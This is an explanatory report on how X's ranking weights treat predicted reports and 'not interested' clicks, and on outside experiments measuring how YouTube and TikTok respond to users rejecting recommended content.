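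Outsiders can't confirm that the live feed runs on the published code, as several commenters pointed out under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, doubted in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that publishing part of the code would bring much clarity, since Grok's role in ranking was unclear. The larger gap for this report is that each weight is multiplied by a predicted probability, and X doesn't publish those probabilities for real users.

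### What a small chance of a report does

Suppose X predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 2% chance of replying to it. At the August weights, the like adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the reply adds 0.02 × 5 = 0.10, for a total of 0.15. A report probability of 0.15 / 234, or about 1 in 1,560, cancels all of it. So does a "not interested" probability of about 1 in 288. (With a like at 0.708 and a reply still at 5, the total is 0.171, and the report probability that cancels it is about 1 in 1,370.)

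A post can drop out of the feed well before its score reaches zero because it competes with other posts for space. If the last place goes to a post with a score of 0.10, the post in the example loses its place once the chance of a report passes 1 in 4,680.

The weight has to be large because reports are rare. Suppose a given viewer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting an ordinary post and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting an abusive one. A weight of −234 takes 0.002 off the ordinary post's score, which hardly matters, and 0.234 off the abusive post's, which would cancel out what the likes and replies added in the example. If a report counted as the opposite of a like, at −0.5, the abusive post would lose only 0.0005 and keep its rank.

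A large weight also magnifies the model's errors. Overestimating the chance of a report by 0.0005 lowers the post's score by 0.117, while the same error in the chance of a like changes it by only 0.00025. The model also has far fewer reports than likes to learn from, so it is probably least accurate at predicting reports, where errors affect the score most.

### Why one report doesn't cancel 468 likes

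X's formula multiplies each weight by the predicted chance that one particular viewer will take the action, so the same post can rank near the top for one person and near the bottom for another. It does not use the number of people who have liked or reported the post. After the August release, a mistaken claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes, based on dividing the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5). *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains the mistake, and X's code now contains a long comment about it.

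If X predicted with certainty that a viewer would like a post, that prediction would add 0.5 to the post's score. A predicted 1 in 468 chance that the same viewer would report the post would subtract 0.5.

### When the negative terms win

If the predicted rejections outweigh everything else, the total is negative, and X rescales it into a narrow band just above zero. Posts with negative totals keep their order among themselves but rank below all other posts. The scoring code from before August, which skills.sh's *x algo scoring* reproduces, already had a separate step like this after the sum.

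The squeeze makes all scores positive, so later discounts lower them as intended. For example, X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. Without the squeeze, this would raise a score of −1 to −0.75.

It also means the correction levels off. Once a post's score is below zero, a further rise in predicted rejection only changes its rank among other posts with negative scores. X doesn't remove the post, but it has little chance of appearing because thousands of candidates compete for 35 places.

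An actual block or mute has a much stronger effect than a predicted one, because X's filters remove every post by that author before any scoring. X lists no equivalent filter for "Not interested", so the effect of that button on later posts depends on what the model learns from it.

### Coordinated reporting

The formula doesn't count reports or subtract 234 points for each one, so a group can't bury a post simply by reporting it a thousand times. This is an advantage over a system that ranks posts by their total likes and dislikes.

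Reports can still affect the ranking through the model's training. Suppose 1,000 accounts report everything a certain journalist posts. The model might learn that accounts like these report this journalist. It would then hide the journalist's posts from the campaigners and people who resemble them, and the intended audience would see no change. Or it might learn that people in general report this journalist, and rank the posts lower for everybody. Raising an ordinary viewer's predicted chance of a report from just 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,560 would cancel the likes and replies in the example. Which of these happens depends on how the model was trained and on whether X screens out campaigns beforehand, and the published weights don't show either.

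A wave of reports could also affect a post outside the formula, by influencing the separate moderation system that X uses to decide whether to show a post, put it behind a warning, or drop it. This system's rules are looser for accounts a user follows. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found 26 checks that apply only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. An author could therefore lose most new readers while followers still saw every post.

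According to Slashdot's summary of a TechCrunch report, people who have posted on X at least ten times in a month can download a file from a page in their settings that shows any labels X has put on their account or posts. The file would show a label that followed a reporting campaign but, as described, not a rise in predicted reports.

### Using rejections to interpret other actions

X's engineers choose the weights, and nobody can check a weight of 0.5 or −234 against a measured quantity. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to derive such numbers from data. They worked with Twitter's notifications, such as "User A just liked User B's tweet", which had a "See less often" button. They reasoned that even a rarely used button can reveal what the common actions mean.

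"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" treats whether a user valued a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable. It assumes that nobody presses "See less often" on a notification they value, which makes the button press an anchor, an observed action with a known relation to the hidden variable.

As an invented example, suppose that 2% of people who click a notification they don't value then press "See less often", and that 0.7% of all people who click press it. Since only dissatisfied people press the button, 0.7 / 2 = 35% of those who clicked must have been dissatisfied, and the other 65% valued what they saw. The same reasoning works for replies, likes and so on.

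The 2% is difficult to estimate because nobody directly observes who is dissatisfied. The researchers estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. They call this method a heuristic, and it is rough, since some random notifications must have been welcome.

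The estimates below come from three days of data on all interactions with these notifications by millions of users. Before any of a user's actions are taken into account, the model's estimated probability that the user values a notification is 0.5.

| Action | Chance that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Turning notifications off | 0 |
| Click | 0.652 |
| Watching the video | 0.772 |
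| Following a link | 0.836 |
| Reply | 0.932 |
| Like | 0.949 |
| Retweet | 0.956 |
| Staying more than 20 seconds | 0.991 |
| Quoting the tweet | 1.0 |

An earlier version of the model had put a click at 0.316, treating it as a sign of dislike. People often click on a notification to find out what it is and only then press "See less often", so they press the button more often after a click. Once the model allowed for this, a click became mild evidence of value. A platform that trained on raw rejection rates could easily make the same error and penalise posts because people had looked at them closely enough to judge them.

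The order in the table is mostly plausible, but the figure for quoting is not. People on Twitter often quote a post to attack it. The method assumes that a dissatisfied person who quotes or replies is as likely to press "See less often" as any other dissatisfied person who opened the notification. But someone who enjoys arguing may never press it, because they want more posts to argue with, and the model would then count them as satisfied. Replies may be overrated for the same reason.

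The researchers deliberately reported no engagement figures because they were trying to measure something else. They also didn't report whether users were happier with notifications chosen this way, but they suggested checking the inferred values against surveys.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's main feed in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruiting 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

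In the study's preprint (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), the algorithm's political tweets were 0.24 standard deviations more partisan than the other feed's, and 0.24 more hostile towards the reader's political opponents. The people who wrote them sounded angrier by 0.75 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about those opponents by 0.17 standard deviations.

Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in a feed of the newest posts, by 0.06, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18.

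Twitter published its formula shortly after the audit. If the weights were similar in February, the algorithm was already heavily penalising predicted negative reactions, such as blocks and reports, while it selected political tweets that people said they didn't want. The audit didn't test a feed without these penalties, so it can't rule out that they prevented a worse result, but they were not enough to make the political tweets match what people said they wanted.

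The researchers also tested a ranking based on users' answers. They gave each tweet 1 point for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the ten highest-scoring of each person's twenty or so tweets. The resulting feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the algorithm's.

Nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Hostility fell mostly because the feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People felt no better about their opponents after reading this feed than after reading the algorithm's. Even a correction that perfectly matched a feed to what users say they want could make it less hostile but more one-sided.

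With only three possible scores, many tweets tied, and the researchers had been breaking ties at random. When they instead favoured tweets without hostility towards the user's opponents, hostility fell sharply and the feed no longer tilted further towards the user's own side. This tie-break applies an outside standard, but only where the user has expressed no preference between two tweets.

Twenty tweets is a very small pool, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. Milli and colleagues note that people might welcome civil posts from the other side if there were more such posts to choose from. The study's participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

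### Angry replies and reading time on today's X

In August 2026, a reply had ten times the weight of a like. The formula gives friendly and furious replies the same weight, much as Facebook's formula once rewarded angry reactions. Whether an infuriating post's score rises or falls therefore depends on how people express their irritation. One predicted "not interested" cancels 43.2 / 5 = 8.64 predicted replies, so if annoyed viewers are nine times as likely to reply as to click "Not interested", their annoyance raises the post's score.

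For original posts between people who follow each other, X adds a bonus of 15 to the reply weight, bringing it to 20. At that weight, only about 2.2 predicted replies are needed to cancel one "not interested". The bonus is presumably meant to encourage conversation between friends, but it also applies to quarrels.

In data from September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues found signs that replies pull the feed away from users' values. The accounts people followed tended to post things in line with their followers' stated values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the algorithm favoured posts that tended to go against them (−0.15). Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well. Replies matched them much less well, and among Democrats they tended slightly to go against those values.

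The researchers suggest a loop in which people reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm learns to show more such posts, and people reply to those too. They say this still needs a causal test. The sample of replies is also very small. The data cover 961 actions by 149 people, and if replies made up 6.8% of these, the same share as of engagement events in the study, the finding rests on about 65 replies. A replication again found that the algorithm ran against Democrats' values (−0.20), but it found a slight fit with Republicans' values (0.04).

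According to Mick, X recently started labelling posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and a labelled post is supposed to get no points for the action it fishes for. One switch that controls this isn't in the public code, so the rule may not be active yet. Even if it is, removing the points only takes these unwanted replies out of the reinforcing loop. The rule also depends on a classifier recognising bait, so a sincere post that starts a vicious argument would presumably keep its points.

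The same code contains an unused rule against what X calls "negativity". It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if its reposts exceeded 7% of its likes, or if its links got unusually many clicks. Unlike the four rejection terms, this rule would depend on how people engaged with a post, so it could apply even if nobody objected.

Meanwhile, X has put more effort into predicting attention. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported in October that X had introduced a ranking model that better predicts how long someone will look at a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. The article points out that an outrageous claim can hold attention as well as a useful explanation. In August each predicted second had a weight of 0.004. If the formula uses the raw number of seconds, a predicted half-minute of reading adds 0.12, almost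 as much as the like and reply in the earlier example. Someone who reads an upsetting post slowly therefore gives X another reason to show them similar posts, and only a predicted rejection lowers those posts' scores.

### When the predicted rejection is close to zero

The model learns to predict clicks on "Not interested", but people can dislike a post without clicking. Suppose 30% of viewers would rather not see a post, but only 1 viewer in 10,000 clicks the button. A model that predicts clicks perfectly will put the chance at 0.0001. At a weight of −43.2, the post loses 0.004 points, about 3% of the 0.15 it gains from likes and replies. X doesn't publish how often people use the button. At one click per 1,000 views, the post would lose 0.043 points, which could certainly be enough to drop it from the feed.

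Even a fairly high chance of rejection doesn't change the ranking if it is the same for every post. If a user has a 1% chance of rejecting each post, every candidate loses 0.432 points and the order stays the same, apart from the effects of later adjustments. The penalty should therefore work best on content that some viewers reject far more often than the rest of their feed, such as spam or abuse. It would be much less effective against political posts that people mildly regret seeing.

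Raising the weight to make up for a weak signal has serious drawbacks. In the example, X would need a weight of −1,500 for "not interested" to cancel the likes and replies, about 35 times the August value. Any post with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being marked "not interested" would lose 1.5 points, ten times what the example post earns, and a small error in the model's prediction could remove a post that almost everyone wanted. People who use the button freely would also get a far stronger correction than people who dislike the same posts but scroll past.

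X could instead predict something more common. If it asked a sample of viewers whether they wanted to see the post and trained a model on their answers, the predicted probability of rejection would be 30% instead of 0.01%, and a weight of −0.5 would cancel the same 0.15.

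## YouTube's dislike and "Not interested" buttons: two experiments

X's published weights determine how much a predicted rejection counts, but they don't show how a person's feed changes after they press "Not interested". Two groups of outside researchers measured this on YouTube in 2021 and 2022. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found that "Not interested" prevented about 11% of unwanted recommendations. Researchers at the University of Michigan found that it removed 88%. The main reason for the gap is how often someone pressed the button.

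### One button, four possible signals

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports Mozilla's experiment, which used a browser extension that volunteers installed. The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to the videos and recommendations they saw on YouTube. It also randomly assigned each volunteer to one of six groups. The button looked the same in the five groups that had it, but its effect differed. In four of them, pressing it sent YouTube a different signal: a dislike, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", or a request to remove the video from the watch history. In the control group, pressing it sent nothing. The sixth group never saw the button.

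Recommendations would change even if the buttons did nothing, for example because a news story fades or because someone who rejects a horror video also stops watching horror. People in the control group also wanted to get rid of videos, so comparing them with the other groups separates the effect of the feedback signal from these changes.

According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the experiment ran from December 2021 to June 2022 and covered 22,722 participants and about 568 million recommended videos. The useful sample was much smaller, because only 6,147 people, roughly a third of those who had the button, rejected any video. They rejected 30,314 videos in total, about five each.

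### How Mozilla measured unwanted recommendations

Ricks and McCrosky paired each rejected video with every video that YouTube later recommended to the same person. They called a pair a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. For example, one participant rejected a list of scary twist endings and then got a list of scary opening scenes from the same channel. Research assistants judged 44,434 of the roughly 163 million pairs by hand, and a machine-learning model trained on their judgements estimated the similarity of the rest.

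Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* puts the rate in the control group at about 2.3%. In other words, about 23 of every 1,000 later recommendations resembled a given rejected video when YouTube had received no signal. Mozilla reports these reductions relative to the control group:

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
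| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

The percentages come from the pairs judged by hand, about 22% of which were bad. The researchers had chosen most of these pairs to cover a wide range of predicted similarity. If the same proportions hold for all recommendations, "Don't recommend channel" would cut the 23 similar videos to about 13, and "Not interested" would cut them to about 20.

"Don't recommend channel" gives YouTube the clearest instruction, and it mostly worked. Recommendations from the rejected channel fell from 0.4% of the total to 0.1%. Some of the remaining recommendations may have appeared because participants searched for the channel and watched it again, but Ricks and McCrosky doubt that this explains all of them. The button was also the most effective control for reducing recommendations of similar videos from other channels.

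All four controls worked somewhat better on the homepage than in the sidebar beside a playing video. Their effect relative to the control group was about the same in the first week as after more than four weeks.

The experiment may understate what the buttons can do. Participants could still use YouTube's own controls, and if some in the control group did, the comparison would miss part of the effect. Some people may also have kept watching videos like the ones they had rejected, which could have led YouTube to keep recommending similar videos.

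### YouTube's reply

In the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*, YouTube spokeswoman Elena Hernandez said that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints" because doing so could create echo chambers. She also said that Mozilla had ignored how YouTube's systems work. TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* covers a similar statement, in which YouTube said that the tools apply to a particular video or channel.

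This is a reasonable objection to the similarity measure. Someone can dislike one list of horror films and want others, and Mozilla itself acknowledged that a single press perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic. Users can also press "Not interested" for reasons unrelated to the topic. YouTube's current help page, *Manage your recommendations & search results*, lists "I've already watched the video" as a reason they can select. A recommender that dropped a topic after every press would make many mistakes.

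The worry about echo chambers is a less convincing reason to keep the buttons weak, because watching videos also narrows a feed. YouTube infers interest in a whole subject from the videos people watch. If it hardly generalises from the videos they reject, the reinforcing loop will be stronger than the corrective one.

### Automated accounts that kept rejecting

In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) tested the controls with 140 sock-puppet accounts in August 2022. Each account first watched 40 videos on one topic, playing up to 30 minutes of each video. The topics were the alt-right (a white nationalist movement), antitheism (atheists who criticise religion), the American political left and the American political right. Watching raised the topic's average share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 7% to 28.5%.

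Each account then spent 40 rounds trying one way of removing the topic. Accounts using "Not interested", for instance, checked the homepage for a video from a list of channels on the topic, pressed the button if they found one, and refreshed the page. The shares below are averages over the four topics, and the last column is the average of the four topics' percentage changes.

| What the account did | Topic's share before | Topic's share after | Average change |
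|---|---|---|---|
| Only refreshed the homepage | 26% | 34% | +32% |
| Opened and disliked recommended videos | 30% | 20% | −30% |
| Watched neutral news | 26% | 16% | −38% |
| Disliked videos it had already watched | 26.5% | 14.5% | −45% |
| Pressed "Don't recommend channel" | 34.5% | 18% | −49% |
| Deleted videos from its watch history | 26.5% | 7% | −77% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 28.5% | 3.5% | −88% |

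Only "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel" produced a statistically significant drop in every topic. Each combination of topic and method had only five accounts, so a change of two percentage points in one topic amounts to a single video. The rise among accounts that only refreshed the page could be chance, but the topic showed no sign of fading by itself once the accounts stopped watching it.

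"Don't recommend channel" worked almost exactly as named. At the end, at most 2% of recommendations came from channels the accounts had rejected, but 16% to 24% came from other channels on the same topic. After "Not interested", none came from rejected channels and at most 10% came from other channels on the topic. Persistent use of "Not interested" therefore came close to filtering out entire topics on the homepage, although YouTube says its controls don't do this.

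The same button had almost no effect on the recommendations beside a playing video, where the topic's share was 30% before the rejections and 31% after them. None of the other methods had a significant effect there either. This is probably because the researchers always collected these recommendations beside a video on the unwanted topic. YouTube's help pages, summarised in Exame's *YouTube recomenda vídeos que você não quer?* (2026) ("Does YouTube recommend videos you don't want?"), describe watch history as the main signal for the homepage and the playing video as the most important one for the "Up next" list.

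An earlier audit by other researchers did find a change in the recommendations beside a playing video, but it compared those next to a video promoting a conspiracy theory with those next to a video debunking it. Liu, Wu and Resnick conclude that the video being played may affect these recommendations more than anything the user did beforehand. Someone who keeps opening videos on a topic therefore can't expect "Not interested" to remove similar ones from the sidebar.

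### Why the estimates differ so much

The automated accounts pressed the buttons far more persistently than Mozilla's volunteers did. If each press removes the same fraction of what remains of a topic, and 40 presses leave 12% of it, then each press removes about 5% (0.948⁴⁰ ≈ 0.12). The accounts didn't press anything in rounds when they found no suitable video, so they probably made fewer than 40 presses. If they made only ten, each would have removed about 19% to leave the same 12%.

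Mozilla's 11% lies between these two values. Its participants rejected about five videos each over several months, possibly on five different subjects, so many subjects may have received only one press. A similar effect per press could therefore produce both results. (This is a rough comparison, since nobody measured how the effect builds up from one press to the next.)

The automated accounts also stopped watching the topic while they were rejecting it, which interrupted the reinforcing loop. Ordinary users keep watching while they reject videos. Mozilla's participants without the extra button gave about one piece of feedback for every 27 videos they watched. Most of those videos were presumably unrelated to what they rejected, but any related ones would have counteracted the feedback.

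The two experiments also measured success differently. The Michigan researchers counted every recommendation from a channel on the topic, and all of an account's rejections concerned that topic. Mozilla compared later recommendations with one rejected video at a time. The person may have been happy to see some of the similar videos, and a recommender that correctly kept those would look ineffective.

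Mozilla's figures also combine the homepage and the sidebar. If half of all recommendations came from each, an 88% reduction on the homepage and no reduction in the sidebar would average 44%.

Finally, the baselines differ. On the automated accounts' homepages, 28.5% of recommendations were on the topic, and the accounts had watched nothing else, so YouTube had one obvious interest to revise. Mozilla's volunteers had varied histories, and only 2.3% of later recommendations resembled a given rejected video. Mozilla also measured against a control group at the same time, while the 88% is relative to each account's own earlier homepage. This last difference doesn't help explain the gap, because the topic's share rose by almost a third among accounts that only refreshed, so comparing with them would put the effect of "Not interested" at about 91%.

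Persistence may also explain why the controls rank differently. "Don't recommend channel" suits someone who presses once, because a single press can remove a whole series of similar videos. One press of "Not interested" gives little indication of why the person objected, but repeated presses on the same topic make the reason clear.

### From one press to a whole population

The reduction across a population is roughly the effect of each press multiplied by how often people press. This estimate is most accurate when the total is small, because each additional press has less effect.

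Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube. They weighted the answers of those who passed attention checks to match YouTube's adult US users by age and gender. They found that 94% knew about the dislike button, but 44% didn't know that "Not interested" existed. Among people who had received unwanted recommendations, 83% of those who knew about "Not interested" had used it to remove them, and 38% of those who knew about the dislike button had used it for that purpose.

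If awareness among people who get unwanted recommendations matches the survey, about 560 of every 1,000 know about "Not interested" and about 464 have used it. If those 464 each got the 11% reduction that Mozilla measured and everyone else got none, the average reduction would be 0.464 × 11%, or about 5%. If those 464 all pressed the button as persistently as the automated accounts did, the average reduction on the homepage would be 0.464 × 88%, or about 41%.

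The same calculation for all four controls gives:

| Control | Know about it | Of those, have used it | Average reduction with Mozilla's effect | Average reduction with the automated accounts' effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 5% | 41% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 12% | 14% |
| Remove from watch history | 51% | 54% | 8% | 21% |
| Dislike a recommended video | 94% | 38% | 4% | 11% |

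These are generous estimates, because someone who has used a button once counts as a user even if they never press it again.

Making "Not interested" as well known as the dislike button would help only moderately. If 83% of those who knew about it still used it, there would be about 778 users instead of 464, and the average reduction, using Mozilla's effect size, would rise from 5% to nearly 9%. More persistent pressing could raise the reduction much further, but forty rounds of rejection to clear one topic is a lot of effort for someone who opened YouTube to relax.

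Making the button easier to reach is another option. YouTube's own controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. Participants with Mozilla's button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, and those without it gave 37. A few very active people made these averages too noisy for the difference to be statistically significant. When the researchers left out anyone who gave more than 50 pieces of feedback, the rates were 50 and 23, a significant difference. However, people without the button may have had fewer reasons to give that much feedback, so the exclusion could have affected the two groups differently.

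Mozilla's volunteers were also unusually motivated. Deccan Herald points out that they had chosen to download the tool, so they weren't representative of YouTube users. Most Kuaishou users rejected videos far less often than they did. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds (2025)* says that getting people to interact with feed controls at all was a recurring problem in earlier research.

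An average also doesn't show that some people get no correction. In the example, 536 of the 1,000 people have never used "Not interested", so the button doesn't change their feeds, however strongly YouTube responds to it. In Mariano and Frasca's model, a feed can be stable on average while some users drift away, and that could still happen when about half of users never use the button.

People's opinions of the buttons fit Mozilla's results better than the results from the automated accounts. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had used "Don't recommend channel" rated its effectiveness at 4.10, ahead of removing videos from the history (3.76), "Not interested" (3.42) and dislikes (2.52). This is what one would expect if most people press the buttons only occasionally. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) gave 762 people a Twitter feed with a working control, a fake one or none, and found a much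 smaller placebo effect than earlier research had reported. Such an effect can make ratings misleading, since a control may feel effective merely because it is there.

### What YouTube has changed since

Both experiments tested YouTube as it was in 2021 and 2022, before Google published its method of training recommenders on dislikes. The buttons may work better now, and some have changed.

In June 2026, YouTube began removing the dislike button from Shorts, its short-video feed. The company said a dislike could mean anything from "poor audio quality" to "not my cup of tea", and that it would rely on "Not interested" and "Don't recommend this channel" instead. According to Republic World's *YouTube Just Quietly Buried the Dislike Button on Shorts*, both options are in a menu, and "Not interested" now lets people pick a reason, such as finding the video boring.

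A press that comes with a reason should be more informative. But YouTube has removed the control that 94% of survey respondents knew about and kept two that far fewer knew about. If the number of presses falls by more than the effect of each one rises, the overall correction will be weaker.

The dislike button remains on longer videos. In October 2026 some users reported that it had moved into a menu there too, but YouTube denied this (Schoon, 2026, *YouTube says it's not hiding the dislike button*). According to Schenck (2026, *Put down your pitchforks*), the change affected only people viewing their own uploads.

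YouTube has also added a way to ask for videos in advance. Liu, Wu and Resnick had criticised the existing buttons because people could use them only after an unwanted video had appeared. With "Your custom feed", people can type a request, such as guided meditations under ten minutes, and get a separate feed alongside the main one. Videos watched there can still influence the main recommendations. The custom feed expires after 30 days without use. YouTube describes the feature as experimental and offers it in English in the United States.

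Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with YouTube's current controls. The closest newer test, *When 'For You' Isn't For You (2026)*, used automated accounts on TikTok, and the researchers caution that real users may express disinterest less persistently than these accounts did.

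## TikTok's "Not interested" button: what happens when users stop pressing it

In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, researchers at Northeastern University tested what happens on TikTok when someone gets rid of a topic and then starts watching it again, which neither YouTube experiment set out to test. Pressing "Not interested" usually reduced a topic more than skipping its videos did, but the topic sometimes came back when the account resumed watching it.

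### Identical copies of one account

The researchers ran automated accounts on three topics: cooking, fitness and sports betting. Each run had three phases of 200 videos from the For You page, TikTok's main feed. In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched 25 of the results. It then scrolled through the feed, watching every video on the topic to the end and skipping the others within two seconds.

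TikTok adapted quickly. Cooking made up 44.5% of the first 200 videos, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped everything. Betting also reached 44.5% and fitness 38%, compared with 1.5% each for accounts that skipped everything. (The language model that sorted the videos missed about a fifth of the cooking videos in a check against human raters, so both cooking figures are probably too low.)

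For the second phase, the researchers made four copies of the account with the same history of watching and skipping in the feed. Two copies skipped every video, and the other two pressed "Not interested" on every video about the topic. Because the copies shared a past, any later differences between their feeds had to come from what they did next or from chance. In the third phase, one copy from each pair went back to watching the topic while the other kept rejecting it. The researchers ran the whole procedure five times per topic, with new accounts each time, for a total of fifteen runs.

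### Pressing compared with skipping

A separate, smaller test on cooking gives the clearest measure of each signal's strength. It used two accounts for each behaviour.

| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking's share of the next 200 videos |
|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% |
| Skipped them | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping cooking videos cut their share of the feed by about half compared with continuing to watch them, and pressing "Not interested" cut it by 84%. After the button was pressed, the share was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking.

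The button's result is more impressive than it looks. The researchers say the accounts that pressed it watched the video first, so each press had to outweigh a watch, the same signal that had filled the feed with cooking videos. Someone who presses the button straight away might get a stronger effect.

Pressing "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten of the fifteen main runs (three of five for cooking, three of five for fitness and four of five for betting). There was no significant difference in the other five.

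In an interview published by the University of Washington (2024), a researcher who had studied real users' data said that scrolling past a video faster didn't seem to affect the algorithm much. This is compatible with the Northeastern result, because skipping a video instead of watching it may matter a lot even if the speed of the skip doesn't.

### When the accounts resumed watching

The researchers counted a "relapse" when the account that resumed watching got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin account, which kept rejecting them.

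| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your ‘Not Interested’ requests?* (2026) reported that rejected topics may start to reappear within minutes after a user stops pressing the button. The experiment doesn't show this because, as the article later mentions, every account that stopped pressing also went back to watching the topic instead of skipping it. Renewed watching could therefore explain all five cases in which a topic returned, even if TikTok still took every press into account.

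The ten runs without a relapse after pressing are weak evidence that the correction lasted. If the twin that kept pressing got 10 cooking videos out of 200, the account that stopped would have needed 25 to count as having relapsed under the researchers' test, so a doubling from 10 to 20 would have been missed.

The test could also err in the other direction. It treats each video as an independent draw, but in a reinforcing loop an early video on a topic makes later ones more likely, so two accounts that behave identically can end up with different feeds by chance. The researchers did check that four copies of one account got similar amounts of cooking content. But each comparison in the third phase used only one pair of accounts, so some of the relapses may have been due to chance.

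### How a topic returns even if TikTok forgets nothing

According to TikTok, its feed also ranks videos by predicted engagement. Pressing "Not interested" presumably lowers the scores of similar videos but doesn't change this ranking rule. Every video the user watches afterwards can raise the scores again, and they fall only if the user rejects more videos. The correction therefore fades once the user stops pressing the button, while watching videos continues to reinforce the recommendations.

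Suppose each watched video raises the odds that the next video is on the same topic by about 10%, a figure invented for illustration. Odds here means the topic's share of the feed divided by the share of everything else. The table shows how long the topic would take to climb back to 30% of the feed.

| Topic's share when watching resumes | Videos the user has to watch | Videos the feed shows meanwhile |
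|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8 | about 40 |
| 4.75% | 22 | about 200 |
| 1.5% | 33 | about 670 |

The topic takes longer to recover when its share of the feed is lower, because the user rarely sees a video that could restart the loop. This fits the experiment, where relapses were more common after skipping, which leaves more of the topic in the feed.

It may also explain why betting came back least often. An account with no particular interests got 17 cooking videos out of 200 but only 3 on betting. TikTok may also treat betting more cautiously, since its rules restrict when gambling content can appear. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Real people can also restart the loop without waiting for the feed, for example by searching for betting tips, which these accounts didn't do in the third phase.

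TikTok may also give old presses less weight as time passes. The experiment was too short to reveal this, because 200 videos is about half of what an average user of the large Chinese platform that ran the bedtime campaign is shown in a day. Mozilla found that YouTube's buttons worked about as well after four weeks as in the first week. The Northeastern researchers checked their copies by reading an account's next 200 videos without signalling any reaction to them. Doing the same after a month's pause would show whether presses expire by themselves.

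Facebook's exposure limit could take effect again whenever exposure rose, but "Not interested" depends on the user noticing that the topic has returned and pressing the button again.

TikTok's option to refresh the feed seems to have a similar weakness. Grover and Wang, who lead product teams at TikTok, describe it as a way to see the feed as a newcomer would. A specialist interviewed by the Mozilla Foundation said that refreshing doesn't delete any of the data TikTok holds about a user and that old interests come back after a while.

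### A changed mind or a relapse

Letting new behaviour override earlier feedback helps the feed adapt when a user's tastes change. Someone who was tired of recipes in June may want them again in December, and a permanent filter would keep TikTok from detecting the change.

The same flexibility is a danger for someone trying to give up betting, because watching a few betting videos on a bad evening could undo weeks of rejecting them. Only the user can say whether they have changed their mind or done something they will regret. TikTok records the same behaviour in both cases, a person watching a kind of video they once rejected.

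The harm from bringing back a rejected topic too early depends on the topic. Unwanted recipes waste a few seconds, but betting videos could lead someone to lose their savings. It would be sensible to require much more evidence of renewed interest before restoring a topic like betting, or to let people choose whether a rejection lasts for a month or until they cancel it.

Some evidence from real users suggests that TikTok's feed does nearly the opposite for at least one sensitive subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) reports a *Washington Post* analysis of 14.8 million videos shown to nearly 900 American users. For each video, the *Post* compared how many of the 50 videos before it and the 50 after it were on the same topic. Undoing the effect of watching one video in full took 1.3 skips for cats or politics and 2.2 skips for mental health.

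These ratios imply that, leaving aside partly watched videos, a user will see more cat videos if they watch over 43% of them (1 in 2.3), and more mental health videos if they watch over 31% (1 in 3.2). Someone who watches 40% of each would therefore see fewer cat videos and more mental health videos. One woman in the article describes a similar experience, saying she can't get rid of videos about ADHD while cat videos soon disappear. Another, who has obsessive compulsive disorder, says that pressing "Not interested" no longer seems to work and that the videos are hurting her recovery.

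TikTok called the *Post*'s method incomplete and said it doesn't reflect how the system works. The analysis is also observational, so something else, such as a search, could have changed both what people watched and what TikTok showed them next. The difference between topics is still worrying. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the *Post* on related research, suggests that mental health videos may persist in people's feeds because people only want to engage with the topic sometimes.

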